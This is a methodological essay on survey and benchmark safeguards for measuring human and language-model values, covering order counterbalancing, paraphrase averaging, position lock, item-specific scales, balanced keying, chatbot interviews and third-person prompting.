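Writing is a form of conduct for a chatbot. When someone asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the chatbot replies with a paragraph, and the position in that paragraph may influence them. Free-text answers are therefore direct evidence of what the model does, provided that the researcher's request resembles what users ask. The blog posts in the political-compass experiment only partly meet this condition, because few users would tell the model to take a clear stance without saying which one.

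## Safeguards that average over wordings and orders

In any format, answers can depend on the order of the options and the exact wording. One remedy is to ask the same question in many versions and average the answers, so that opposing effects cancel out. This is practical with language models because a researcher can ask them one question hundreds of times. But averaging can hide a bias instead of removing it.

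### Balancing the order

Counterbalancing means presenting every order equally often, so order effects cancel in the average. Randomising the order does roughly the same, with some imbalance by chance. A yes/no item needs two versions. An item with four options has 24 orders, but four of them (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC) are enough to put each option in each position once. A rating scale has only two usable orders, forwards and reversed. The software described in *QSTN* (2025) randomises or reverses both questions and options automatically.

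Suppose that 20% of respondents always choose whatever comes first, and 80% of the rest say yes. The result is 84% when "yes" comes first and 64% when it comes second, so the average is 74%. In general, if a fraction $f$ choose the first option whatever it is and a share $s$ of the others say yes, the average is

$$\frac{f}{2} + (1-f)\,s$$

Counterbalancing therefore splits the position-driven answers evenly, which pulls the result towards 50% instead of recovering the 80%. The 20-point gap between the versions shows how large $f$ is, but the gap is visible only in the separate results for each version.

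Answering by position hardly changes the counterbalanced average for people. If true support is 60% and $f = 0.025$, roughly the gain from first place in the Ohio elections, the average would be 59.75%. For a model that answers by position half the time, it would be 55%.

Question order is harder to balance. Averaged over both question orders, Gallup's 1997 poll on honesty gives Bill Clinton 53.5% and Al Gore 64%. Gore's lead is 10.5 points, compared with 18 points when only the answers about whichever man came first are counted. Averaging spread the earlier question's influence over both men but did not remove it. Using only each respondent's first answer would remove it but discard half the data.

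### More repeats or more wordings

A paraphrase set is several wordings of one item, used to average or compare the answers. Repeated sessions ask a model the same wording again in new conversations. Averaging across repeated sessions evens out the randomness in single answers but doesn't remove any wording effect.

If a researcher asks $k$ wordings $n$ times each, the variance of the average is

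$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{kn}$$

where $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation between wordings and $\sigma_r$ is the residual standard deviation, the variation that remains when the wording stays the same. Suppose answers run from 0 to 1, $\sigma_w$ is 0.2, $\sigma_r$ is 0.4 and the researcher can afford 100 queries. The standard error, the typical distance between the average and the value it estimates, is

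$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04}{1} + \frac{0.16}{100}} \approx 0.20$$

for one wording asked 100 times, and

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04}{10} + \frac{0.16}{100}} \approx 0.07$$

for ten wordings asked ten times each. A hundred wordings asked once each would bring it down to about 0.04.

A researcher who asked one wording 100 times and ignored the variance between wordings would report a standard error of $0.4/\sqrt{100} = 0.04$, which is five times too small. Extra repeats widen the gap, because the reported error keeps shrinking while the real one stays at about 0.20. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) adds terms for items and models to the formula, and shows this failure in data on models judging pairs of chatbot replies. With 2,000 comparisons, 95% confidence intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the average over all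 judges and prompts only 78% of the time. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) likewise warns against reporting agreement between repeats of a fixed prompt as a judge's reliability.

Other evidence suggests that repeats alone add little. *GYROval* cites an experiment in which GPT-4 compared pairs of answers. With six repeats in one order, it agreed with people's judgements 60.9% of the time. Splitting the six repeats between the two orders raised that to 62.5%. *GYROval* also cites a study in which going from one repeat to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365, where 1 is perfect. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, 83% of combinations of question and model gave the same answer in all 33 draws, which included both option orders, so one draw would have been enough for those combinations.

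*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) treats separate conversations with a model as comparable to individual survey respondents. But every conversation comes from the same model, so running more of them only gives a larger sample of that model's randomness. *GYROval* ran each of 225 scenarios 30 times on most of its models. Counting every run as independent would turn 225 observations into 6,750 and make the standard error about 5.5 times too small.

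Researchers who survey people seldom need repeated sessions, because a large sample already averages out individual wavering. Asking the same person again mainly measures response stability. The formula still applies if $n$ is the number of people who read each wording. For example, a survey of 1,000 people could give each of ten wordings to a different group of 100 people.

### Six to twenty paraphrases of each question

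*Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis (Johnson, 2026), gives the fullest account of a paraphrase set for value questions. It describes experiments in 2022 with LaMDA and PaLM, two Google models since retired. Johnson wrote 6 to 20 paraphrases of each selected World Values Survey item, such as "How much does family matter in your life?" for a question on the importance of family. Johnson then calculated the probability the model gave to each listed answer under each paraphrase, and averaged these probabilities across the paraphrases.

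Results from single wordings were unstable, and even capitalizing "God" could change the distribution of answers. Averaging over sets of paraphrases raised both PaLM models' scores on the traditional-to-secular axis of the survey's cultural map, from 0.29 to 0.59 for the smaller model and from 0.35 to 0.60 for the larger one. It also narrowed the gap between them.

However, the models responded differently to near-synonymous answer labels. They gave a higher probability to "somewhat important" than to "moderately important", and a low probability to "rather important" whatever the question. "Rather important" is one of the World Values Survey's own options, so avoiding it means departing from the survey. The models also leaned towards positive answers, especially "very important". Averaging over question wordings couldn't remove that tendency, because it affected the answers to all of them.

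Johnson therefore estimated how probable each label was without a substantive question, and divided the label's probability on the real question by that baseline. Suppose a model gives "very important" 60% and "not very important" 40% on religion, but 75% and 25% when the prompt has no substantive question. Dividing gives 0.8 and 1.6, which rescale to 33% and 67%. The correction reverses the answer, so the result depends heavily on how the researcher measured the baseline. In one passage, Johnson also describes replacing the model's baseline with one from the human survey data, which would make the model look more like people than it is.

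### Which wordings belong in the set

Messing's formula assumes that all the wordings measure the same thing, with the same task and answer format. In a test of factual knowledge, accuracy across four prompts ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, and prompt wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the overall estimate. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and as a result many responses ran too long and were cut off. Counting those as wrong would have raised wording's share of that variance to 70%. Messing excluded the prompt because it changed the answer format.

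Value questions rarely give such a clear reason to exclude a wording. The "forbid" and "allow" versions in Rugg's experiment (54% and 75% opposed) average to 64.5%. With two "forbid" versions that gave the same result and one "allow" version, the average would have been 61%. Neither average is more correct. Researchers can at least choose the wordings before seeing any answers and publish the list.

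Paraphrasing can also add noise. *GYROval* reports that Nguyen and Ahmad lowered the noise-to-signal ratio of their least stable item from 1.45 to 0.95 by restoring the survey's original phrasing.

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, measured how often four families of models gave their most common answer when one feature of the prompt changed. On opinion questions the figure was 0.93 for synonyms, 0.89 for paraphrased instructions, 0.77 for new option labels, 0.74 for new formatting and 0.33 for shuffled options. For researchers with a limited budget, this suggests varying the option order and formatting before looking for more synonyms.

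The figure for shuffled options may be too low. It was only 0.49 even on factual questions, and Kamal and colleagues mention tracking answers through a shuffle only for questions with a correct answer. If they compared option letters on the opinion questions, a model that chose the same answer after a shuffle would have looked inconsistent because the answer's letter had changed. Their paraphrases changed the instructions around the item, so we learn little about the effect of rewording the item itself.

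The best allocation depends on the task. When Messing had models rate the safety of chatbot replies, prompt wording explained less than 0.5% of the variance and the choice of judge explained 43.8%. Messing recommends a small pilot that varies several features together. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses such a design on data that include a Moral Machine set. Each model compares every pair of items under four prompts and in both orders, with repeated samples of each combination.

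### When a fixed letter looks like neutrality

When answer order is counterbalanced, a model that always picks the same letter chooses each answer 50% of the time, the same as a model with no preference. Won, Jang and Kim (2026) showed in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* that this happens in practice and called it position lock.

They put 18 dilemmas with no right answer, such as keeping a confidence or helping someone, to nine models in Korean. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times, 20 in each order. To measure how firmly a model took sides, the researchers averaged

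$$2 \times \left|P - 0.5\right|$$

over the dilemmas, where $P$ is the share of answers that favour one particular side. The score is 0 if every dilemma splits evenly and 1 if the model always takes the same side of each.

A model counted as locked onto one letter if its most common answer letter was the same in both option orders. On one dilemma, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 draws in each order, so it chose each side half the time and $P$ was exactly 0.5. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options were swapped and chose the same side 93% of the time.

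DeepSeek V4 Flash chose the same letter regardless of option order on all 18 dilemmas, Opus on 11 and Claude Sonnet 5 on nine. These three models also seemed the most neutral, with scores of 0.06, 0.34 and 0.48. The other six repeated their letter on at most four dilemmas and scored 0.77 or more. DeepSeek chose B on 95% of draws, so a model's favoured letter need not be A.

Some repetition happens by chance. In 20 draws, a truly indifferent model has a 41.2% chance of a majority for A, the same chance of a majority for B, and a 17.6% chance of a tie. The chance of the same majority in both orders is

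$$2 \times 0.412^2 \approx 0.34$$

or about six dilemmas out of 18. DeepSeek is far above that level and Opus is probably above it, but Sonnet's nine could be chance.

### Access route and prompt language

The three models had answered through client programs, which can add their own instructions or limit how much a model reasons. Won and colleagues then queried the models directly through the companies' programming interfaces (APIs), first without reasoning and then with it.

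| Model | Measure | Client program | Direct API | Direct API, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | takes sides (0 to 1) | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| | same letter in both orders | 61% | 39% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | takes sides (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| | same letter in both orders | 50% | 28% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | takes sides (0 to 1) | 0.06 | no result | 0.63 |
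| | same letter in both orders | 100% | no result | 22% |

An auditor would have called these models neutral after testing them through the client programs, but would have found clear preferences through the API. Won and colleagues claim only that the low scores don't show that the models are neutral, not that the results with reasoning are the models' true values.

Hidden instructions are plausibly part of the cause. Adding agent-style instructions to the direct API moved the share of answers favouring a given side by an average of 17 percentage points for Opus and 13 for Sonnet. The instructions also stopped Opus from refusing to choose, which it had done in 85 of 720 draws. But they didn't reproduce the client program's pattern of answers.

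Translating the dilemmas into English also moved the answers of eight models by an average of 15 to 26 points and reversed the preferred side on two to six dilemmas per model. Opus's score for taking sides rose from 0.66 to 0.82. That comparison doesn't include lock rates, so it can't show whether the lock depends on language. A later model, Claude Opus 5, repeated its letter on at most one dilemma in English and on three in Korean, but its reasoning settings also differed.

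The researchers' software produced one false lock. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to choose in 26 of 40 draws on one dilemma, writing for example that it could not "reduce this choice to A or B", but the program recorded a letter from those sentences as its answer. Saving the full text of every response lets researchers find such errors.

### Whether a fixed letter can mean indifference

*Utility Engineering* instead interprets choosing the same letter in both orders as a sign of indifference. When GPT-4o chose between a car and $3,000, it answered A in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. Evidently, the letter determined its answer only when the options were close in value. If so, the 50% that comes from averaging the two orders is a fair summary of its preference between the car and $3,000.

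Both explanations may be right for different items. Changing the stakes, as in the car example, would help to tell them apart, but Won and colleagues didn't do this. Indifference seems unlikely to explain DeepSeek's answers, since it took sides on most dilemmas once it could reason. However, the reasoning may have formed those preferences.

A model can judge clear cases correctly and still choose by position in close ones. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) had models compare two responses against a list of criteria. When the criteria settled the matter, the models were right every time in both orders. In the 1,345 cases where the criteria conflicted, five models chose the same response in both orders only 5% to 13% of the time, and other models never did.

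Position lock is not universal. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, moving an answer to first place raised its share by only about two points. Since a balanced average can't show whether a model followed the content or repeated a letter, Won and colleagues recommend also reporting the share of items with a repeated letter and the share expected by chance. If many items are locked, they also report the score on the rest, which was 0.62 for Opus and 0.87 for Sonnet. These scores cover only the dilemmas on which the models followed the content, so they can't replace the overall score.

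### Biases that every version shares

Averaging cancels effects that push answers in opposite directions, but not a bias that is the same in every version. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) shows both cases on the Political Compass Test. The researchers gave the test to eight models in 14 languages, sampling 300 combinations of wording, layout and other features for each set-up. They also reversed the order of the answers and the order of the letters beside them separately, which made four versions.

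In the usual order, a model that always picked the first answer, "strongly disagree", would score 4.36 points towards the authoritarian end of a scale from −10 to 10. Its average score over the four versions would be at the centre, so it would look moderate. In every condition, the smallest model tested, with 1 billion parameters, got the score that answers unrelated to the content would produce. A model that always agreed would still have an average score away from the centre, because agreement has a political meaning on this test whatever the order.

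Such a tendency to agree may be common. *GYROval* cites a study of 56 models and 29 questionnaires that compared agreement with statements and with their reversed counterparts. The correlation was between −0.69 and −0.82 in people, as expected if they respond to the content. It was between +0.61 and +0.81 in models, so models that agreed more with the original statements also agreed more with the reversed ones. A set of paraphrases can't detect this tendency unless it includes reversed statements.

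A bias shared across test conditions can make results look more reliable. *GYROval* found that its ranking of 20 models held up across roles, topics, languages and temperatures (settings for how random a model's output is), although absolute scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. But its main experiment never varied the order of the two options. In the 141 items where the researchers could identify which option raised the score, that option came second 129 times. A model that tended to choose the second option would therefore have scored higher in every condition, which would have helped keep its rank stable. An early pilot found no substantial order effect, but its records omit the size of any effect and the models tested.

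### Reporting the range

An average is more informative when it is reported with the result for each version. For example, in the scale-reversal experiment by Williams and colleagues, Phi-3-mini's mean answer when answering as a person over 30 was 0.47 with the scale in one direction and 0.27 in the other. Reporting "0.37, from 0.27 to 0.47 depending on scale direction" shows that neither version produced the average.

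A range like this covers only the versions the researcher tried, and adding versions can only widen it. The standard deviation between wordings is more useful for comparing studies, but it takes more than a few wordings to estimate well. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* found that, in simulations with three wordings, the middle 90% of estimates of a reliability coefficient ranged from 0.67 to 0.99.

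In surveys of people, a developer can check whether the lowest and highest results across wordings would lead to the same decision. All three wordings in YouGov's experiment on a pause in AI development showed majority support. In the invented survey about an AI assistant and a doctor, the average of 55% suggests a small majority, but the two wordings gave 62% and 48%.

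## Safeguards that change the question

Averaging over many versions of a question can't remove a fault that all of them share, such as an agree/disagree format or a missing option. Survey designers can instead rewrite the question. A split-ballot experiment can show that a rewrite changes the answers, but not which version is better. Judging that requires outside evidence, such as the known views of a group or a correlation with answers to related questions.

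### The word "ban" in a grid

Surveys often put several items in a grid, with one heading for all the rows. In early 2025, YouGov asked 2,452 people whether they supported or opposed a ban on each of five things. One group saw the word "ban" only in the heading, and another saw it there in bold and underlined. The third group saw "ban" in each row. The table shows support for some of the bans, including one on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) initiatives.

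| Proposed ban | Group | "Ban" in heading | Bold in heading | "Ban" in each row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEI initiatives | Democrats | 60% | 56% | 14% |
| DEI initiatives | Republicans | 39% | 44% | 78% |
| Transgender athletes in college sports | Republicans | 33% | 42% | 91% |
| Transgender athletes in college sports | Independents | 32% | 47% | 69% |
| TikTok | Republicans | 48% | 47% | 56% |
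| Variable ticket prices | Democrats | 39% | 34% | 53% |

Democrats generally support DEI initiatives and Republicans generally oppose them, so the first two rows have the parties the wrong way round until "ban" moves from the heading into the row. Many people apparently skipped the heading and answered whether they liked DEI rather than whether they supported a ban. Bold type had no significant effect on any of the five topics.

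Because the parties' positions on DEI are well known, this is unusually good evidence that the new version is more accurate, at least on that topic. There was no similar expectation to check the ticket-price answers against. YouGov also compared only grids with other grids, so separate questions might be more accurate still. A developer who lists AI features under the heading "Should the law forbid the following?" could likewise record people who dislike a feature as opponents of a ban on it.

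### Interviews before the survey

In cognitive interviews, a small number of people answer draft questions and explain how they understood each question and reached their answer. A few such interviews might have exposed the problem with the grid, for example if a Democrat had ticked "support" for a ban on DEI and then praised DEI.

There is some evidence that cognitive interviews identify bad questions. *Evaluating survey questions* compared several ways of testing 15 questions before use. The methods often disagreed about which questions were worst, but the results of cognitive interviews agreed considerably with statistical estimates of validity. The comparison doesn't show that questions rewritten after such interviews are better.

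Expert review is another way to screen questions. In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) developed a measure of whether users feel that an AI system acts on their values. They collected 1,429 items from existing questionnaires, removed duplicates and irrelevant items to leave 274, and had seven experts judge those. They then asked 607 users to rate the best 106 and used the ratings to produce a final scale of 13 items. The scale gave consistent results in a new sample of 259 people, but it wasn't compared with a scale developed without these steps, so it's unclear how much the screening contributed.

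### Scales written for the question

Besides encouraging acquiescence, the agree/disagree format can give opposite views the same score. For example, one person might disagree with the statement "An AI assistant should usually ask before contacting a doctor" because they think it should always ask, and another because they think it should never ask. An item-specific scale avoids this by offering answers from "never" to "always" to the question "How often should an AI assistant ask before contacting a doctor?"

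Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, tested the two formats in the European Social Survey. Each person answered questions on the same topic twice, about an hour apart, and random groups received different formats. The researchers split the answers into parts:

$$Y = hT + e \qquad T = vF + mM$$

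Here $Y$ is the recorded answer, $T$ is its stable part and $e$ is random error. $F$ is the person's opinion and $M$ is their habitual way of using that format, such as agreeing with everything. With all the variables except $e$ standardised, $h^2$ is the reliability and $v^2$ is the validity. Their product, which the researchers call quality, is the share of the variation in answers that reflects people's opinions. For a statement that doctors usually discuss treatment with patients, reliability was 0.59 and validity was 0.62, so quality was about 0.37.

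| Topic | Countries | Quality, item-specific | Quality, agree/disagree or true/untrue |
|---|---|---|---|
| How doctors treat patients (two questions) | 14 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.18–0.40 |
| The respondent's job | 10 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.58–0.64 |
| How many immigrants to admit | 23 | 0.76–0.89 | 0.44–0.51 |
| Effects of immigration | 23 | 0.76–0.81 | 0.21–0.47 |

A small part of the gap may come from when people answered. On admitting immigrants, the quality of the item-specific questions fell from 0.85–0.89 in the main questionnaire to about 0.76 when people answered the same questions again later. The agree/disagree versions, which also came later, reached only 0.44–0.51.

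A third question about doctors, which isn't in the table, had the opposite result. It asked whether doctors keep the whole truth from patients, and its quality was 0.21 with the item-specific scale and 0.48 with one of the agree/disagree versions. Saris and colleagues suspect that respondents didn't know the answer. People may also know too little to answer many questions about AI, and a better scale can't fix that.

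Later experiments were less favourable to item-specific questions. *Much ado about acquiescence* (Lelkes and Weiss, 2015) used two waves of a US election survey that had asked about political efficacy, people's sense that they can influence politics, in both agree/disagree and item-specific formats. The two formats were equally reliable and valid, even among the people most likely to acquiesce.

The two studies use "validity" differently. Saris and colleagues mean freedom from habits tied to the format, while Lelkes and Weiss looked at whether answers were related to other measures as expected. But the first should affect the second. A correlation with an outside measure grows with the square root of quality, so raising quality from 0.45 to 0.76 should multiply it by

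$$\sqrt{0.76/0.45} \approx 1.3$$

as long as the outside measure doesn't share the habit. A correlation of 0.30 would become 0.39. Lelkes and Weiss's result therefore counts against a gain of that size on political efficacy, though it can't rule one out on other subjects.

Dykema, Garbarski and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Trust in Medical Researchers*, randomly assigned 64 people to answer a questionnaire about trust with either agree/disagree or item-specific questions. The agree/disagree version was more reliable, but neither was more valid. People seemed to think harder about the item-specific questions, but they were also more inclined to choose the last option on some of them.

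Acquiescence can raise reliability without improving measurement, because someone who agrees with everything answers very consistently. *Improving social media measurement in surveys* found that it had inflated the reliability of many scales of Facebook use. A 2022 review of experiments comparing item-specific and agree/disagree questions, quoted in a Korean blog post, counted three studies in which item-specific questions were more valid, six with no consistent difference and none that favoured agree/disagree. For reliability, five studies favoured item-specific questions, two favoured agree/disagree and two found no difference. Switching to item-specific questions will probably not harm validity, and it may help a good deal.

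### Balanced keying

A survey that has to keep the agree/disagree format can use balanced keying, wording half the statements in one direction and half in the other. Suppose that 20% of people agree with everything and that 30% of the rest want an AI assistant to contact a doctor. Then 44% will agree with the statement that it should, and 24% will disagree with the statement that it shouldn't. The average is 34%, which is closer than either figure to the 30% among people who responded to the content.

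Saris and colleagues object that balancing puts people who agree with every statement near the middle of the scale, although there is no reason to think they belong there. Reversed statements are also harder to answer. In the experiment on doctors, two statements had a reliability of about 0.59 when worded with "usually" and 0.45 when worded with "rarely".

Leaving a scale unbalanced can be worse when researchers want to know which opinions go together. Suppose people who trust AI companies tend to oppose regulating them. If a survey measures both opinions by asking people whether they agree with statements, those who agree with everything will appear to trust the companies and to want regulation. Enough of them could make the relationship look positive. Across 160 tests, *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) found that acquiescence could severely distort such relationships and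 even reverse them. Balanced scales and statistical models changed the estimates, but the results depended on the remedy. In the Facebook study, balanced scales, item-specific questions and statistical correction all appeared to reduce the bias.

### An answer for people who want neither option

The Moral Machine dispute shows that offering an answer like the equal-treatment option can matter a lot, and so can its wording. A developer who adds such an answer should therefore test several wordings, including an exact description of what the system would do.

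Inviting respondents to say "don't know" has less support as a safeguard, because Krosnick and colleagues found that it did not clearly improve the opinions respondents still gave.

### Concrete scenarios

People may reject an abstract term without rejecting the idea behind it. In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) surveyed Sri Lankans in Sinhala, Tamil and English to build an alignment target for language models. When asked how important "political freedom" was, many pilot respondents chose the "not very important" options. Respondents endorsed the idea more strongly when it appeared in a scenario. Muthugala and colleagues concluded that people were unfamiliar with the term, and they used scenarios for other abstract values too.

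They give no figures for the pilot, and the two questions differed in more than vocabulary. One asked how important something was, and the other asked people to judge a situation. If the situation involved police questioning a villager who had criticised a minister online, a respondent could side with the villager out of sympathy or dislike of the police and still think that political freedom matters less than jobs. Both answers would be sincere, but they would answer different questions.

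A single scenario also covers only part of an idea. A respondent who supports the villager might still oppose letting an unpopular party stand for election. Several scenarios that vary the speaker, the target and the punishment would show whether people are responding to the freedom itself or to the details of one scenario.

The final survey combined direct questions with scenarios and had 205 respondents. Muthugala and colleagues kept the 40 of 51 candidate values that more than half of respondents endorsed. They used these to produce about 150,000 training examples in English, which they then translated into Sinhala. Only 43% of respondents endorsed political freedom, 10.7% democracy and 7.9% opposition to corruption. It is hard to believe that so few people object to corruption, and the researchers caution that the low figures reflect how the survey put these values into questions and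 shouldn't be taken as a direct measure of their importance. The cut-off still excluded all three values from the alignment target.

### Interviews by a chatbot

Moral Graph Elicitation, which Klingefjord and colleagues developed in 2024, replaces fixed survey items with a conversation. It is based on the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that a value is a criterion people use to make choices and care about for its own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a friend may want it to be both open and intimate. Only intimacy counts as a value, because being open is just a practical requirement.

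The process has four steps:

1. The researchers choose a specific request that a user might make of an AI model, such as a Christian girl asking what to do about a possible abortion.
2. A chatbot interviews each participant about what matters in answering it.
3. The interview leads to a "values card", which describes what to pay attention to. One participant's criterion was whether the model could help the girl find people with more life experience.
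4. Participants see pairs of cards and say which value is wiser in that situation.

The votes form a "moral graph", in which each link records that people judged one card wiser than another in a particular context. A model could draw on the wisest cards when it replies, though Klingefjord and colleagues left the training for later work.

In a trial with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not judged the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked at the top, although nobody had named those people as experts in advance.

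These results show that participants liked the process, but not that a different interviewer would have produced the same graph. Participants also said they came away with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. The interview may have helped them find a value they already held or construct a new one.

An AI interviewer can introduce its own wording effects. Its follow-up questions depend on what each participant has said, so participants don't all answer the same questions. If it tends to ask "What worries you about this?", more cards will be about avoiding harm than if it tends to ask "What would a good outcome look like?"

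The cards are another possible source of bias. A person may approve a well-written summary because it sounds better than what they said, much as people tend to agree with survey statements. A card may win a comparison because of its phrasing, and asking which is "wiser" may favour cautious or traditional values more than asking which is "better" would. These risks are inferences from experiments on ordinary questions, but researchers could test them by randomly assigning participants to interviewers with different instructions and comparing the resulting graphs.

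### Deliberation

A deliberative poll surveys a random sample, gives people balanced information and time to discuss it in small groups, and then surveys them again. Comparing the two surveys shows how deliberation changed opinion, but not whether opinion now depends less on the wording of the question.

To find out whether deliberation reduces the wording effect, researchers would have to use both wordings before and after the discussion. In the invented survey about AI and doctors, support was 62% with "alert" and 48% with "report". If support after discussion were 70% and 68%, deliberation would have nearly removed the wording effect. If it were 72% and 58%, people would have changed their minds, but the gap would still be 14 points. A deliberative poll on AI would need this design to count as evidence for the safeguard.

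The experiments on individual reflection and on "forbid" and "allow" give little reason to expect that discussion would close the gap. The vote behind *Collective Constitutional AI* does not test this either, because participants voted on one another's statements without discussing them as a group.

### Which remedies have the best support for people

This ranking goes by the evidence that a remedy makes answers more accurate, which is different from how much it changes them.

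| Rank | Remedy | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Key word in each row of a grid | randomised test that corrected a known error | one experiment on one kind of question |
| 2 | Item-specific scales | four experiments in up to 23 countries | other experiments found no gain |
| 3 | Option to treat people equally | split-ballot test and follow-ups with other wordings | support depends on the wording in close cases |
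| 4 | Balanced keying | reduces bias in comparisons of scales | reversed statements are less reliable |
| 5 | Cognitive interviews | agreement with validity estimates for 15 items | finding a fault doesn't guarantee a better rewrite |
| 6 | Concrete scenarios | a pilot observation without figures | may measure something else |
| 7 | Moral Graph Elicitation | participants' approval | approval doesn't show that wording matters less |
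| 8 | Deliberation | indirect | reflection often fails to help |

The first remedy addresses a narrow problem. Most surveys about AI would gain more from the second, because agree/disagree statements are so common.

### Rewording questions for language models

Researchers have tried similar remedies on language models. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, studied models that answer surveys as simulated people. They gave 5,441 invented profiles, with details such as age, race and party, to two Llama models and GPT-4.1-mini, and compared the models' answers to ten political questions with those of real Americans. The models tended to give socially approved answers more often than people did.

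Chapala and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt. One reworded the questions in neutral terms and in the third person, asking what "this respondent" would think. Another, reverse-coding, reversed the meaning of the questions. "Priming" encouraged the model to reason analytically, and a "preamble" encouraged it to be sincere.

The researchers measured the distance between the models' answers and people's, and separately how far the models leaned towards the approved answer. Both measures are necessary because the distance can fall while the lean stays the same. Suppose 50% of people want more spending on health insurance, 20% want less and 30% want no change, while a model's figures are 70%, 0% and 30%. If a new prompt changes the model's figures to 70%, 10% and 20%, the distance (Jensen–Shannon divergence) falls from 0.078 to 0.022, but the model still chooses the approved answer,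 more spending, 20 points too often.

The neutral, third-person version moved two of the three models' answers closer to people's and made those models choose approved answers less often. Reverse-coding had mixed results, and neither priming nor the preamble systematically helped. But the experiment had only ten questions, and a gain that comes mostly from a few of them may not recur on others. When Chapala and colleagues allowed for this, most of the average effects were no longer reliable.

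Putting the questions in the third person, without the other edits, worked best. It reliably improved both measures for the smaller Llama model and reduced the lean towards socially approved answers for GPT-4.1-mini. It is also a cleaner comparison than the full rewording, which changed some of the answer options as well. It remains unclear which bias the change reduced. On every question where one answer was more socially approved, that answer was also more left-leaning, so the models may have been choosing answers because they were left-leaning, not because they were approved.

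The result doesn't transfer directly to a model's own values. When a question asks what a described American would think, researchers can look up the true answer. Asking a model what "an AI assistant" would do, instead of what "you" would do, may change the question. Blandfort and Pawar's experiment is somewhat encouraging, since models' predictions about AI agents in general were at least as accurate as their predictions about themselves.

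Balanced keying is more useful for detecting response bias in models than for correcting it. In the 56-model study that *GYROval* cites, habits unrelated to the content explained 81% to 90% of the variation in models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's. When all the statements pointed the same way, the models' answers looked consistent (0.85 to 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect). With balanced statements, consistency dropped towards zero or below. Averaging can remove the habit of agreeing, but in these models the result may contain little that reflects the content of the statements.

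### A benchmark made of scenarios

*GYROval*, published in September 2026, replaces survey statements with scenarios. Each one describes a situation and offers two legitimate courses of action, one of which expresses, for example, obedience and the other personal autonomy. The score is the share of choices on one side. There are seven themes, such as family and work, eight aspects of values, and four roles for the model: advising someone, acting as an agent, choosing on a person's behalf and judging someone else's behaviour. Every combination appears once, which makes

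$$7 \times 8 \times 4 = 224$$

scenarios. Because the themes and roles are fully crossed, a model can't score high simply because most of the scenarios about autonomy happen to be about family.

Averaged over 20 models, the share of choices on the secular or autonomous side was 0.57 when the model acted as an agent and 0.80 when it judged someone else. The role alone may not explain that gap, since each role had its own scenarios. The top of the ranking was steady, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 first or second in every role, but models in the middle moved a lot. T-lite, a Russian model, went from 19th to 4th on one of the two value scales when its role changed.

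Models are less likely to have memorised new scenarios than a published questionnaire. But *GYROval* has no abstract version of the same items, so it can't show that scenarios work better. It also has no human answers and no paraphrases. The two options always appear in the same order, and the second was on average longer and more hedged than the first. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models tested, wrote the scenarios, and three experts reviewed them.

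Scenarios and questionnaires may also measure different things. *GYROval* cites a study that compared models' questionnaire answers with their free-text completions of situations. The typical correlation within a model was close to zero (0.04).

### Which remedies have the best support for models

| Rank | Remedy | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowing "equal" or "depends" when comparing values | stated priorities matched choices much better in several models | the match disappeared for many models that could also decline in the dilemmas |
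| 2 | Third person alone | reliable gains on at least one measure in two of three models | tested on simulated people |
| 3 | Full neutral rewording | average gains in two of three models | mostly unreliable beyond the ten questions |
| 4 | Reversed statements | expose the habit of agreeing | mixed results as a remedy |
| 5 | Scenarios | fairly stable order of models | no comparison with abstract items |
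| 6 | Priming and preambles | controlled test | no systematic benefit |

The first remedy comes from Mahajan and colleagues' comparison of models' stated priorities with their choices in dilemmas. It ranks above third-person wording because the evidence for it concerns the models' own answers and covers more models. Scenarios rank above priming and preambles only because those two kinds of instruction failed a test, and nobody has yet tested scenarios in a comparable way.
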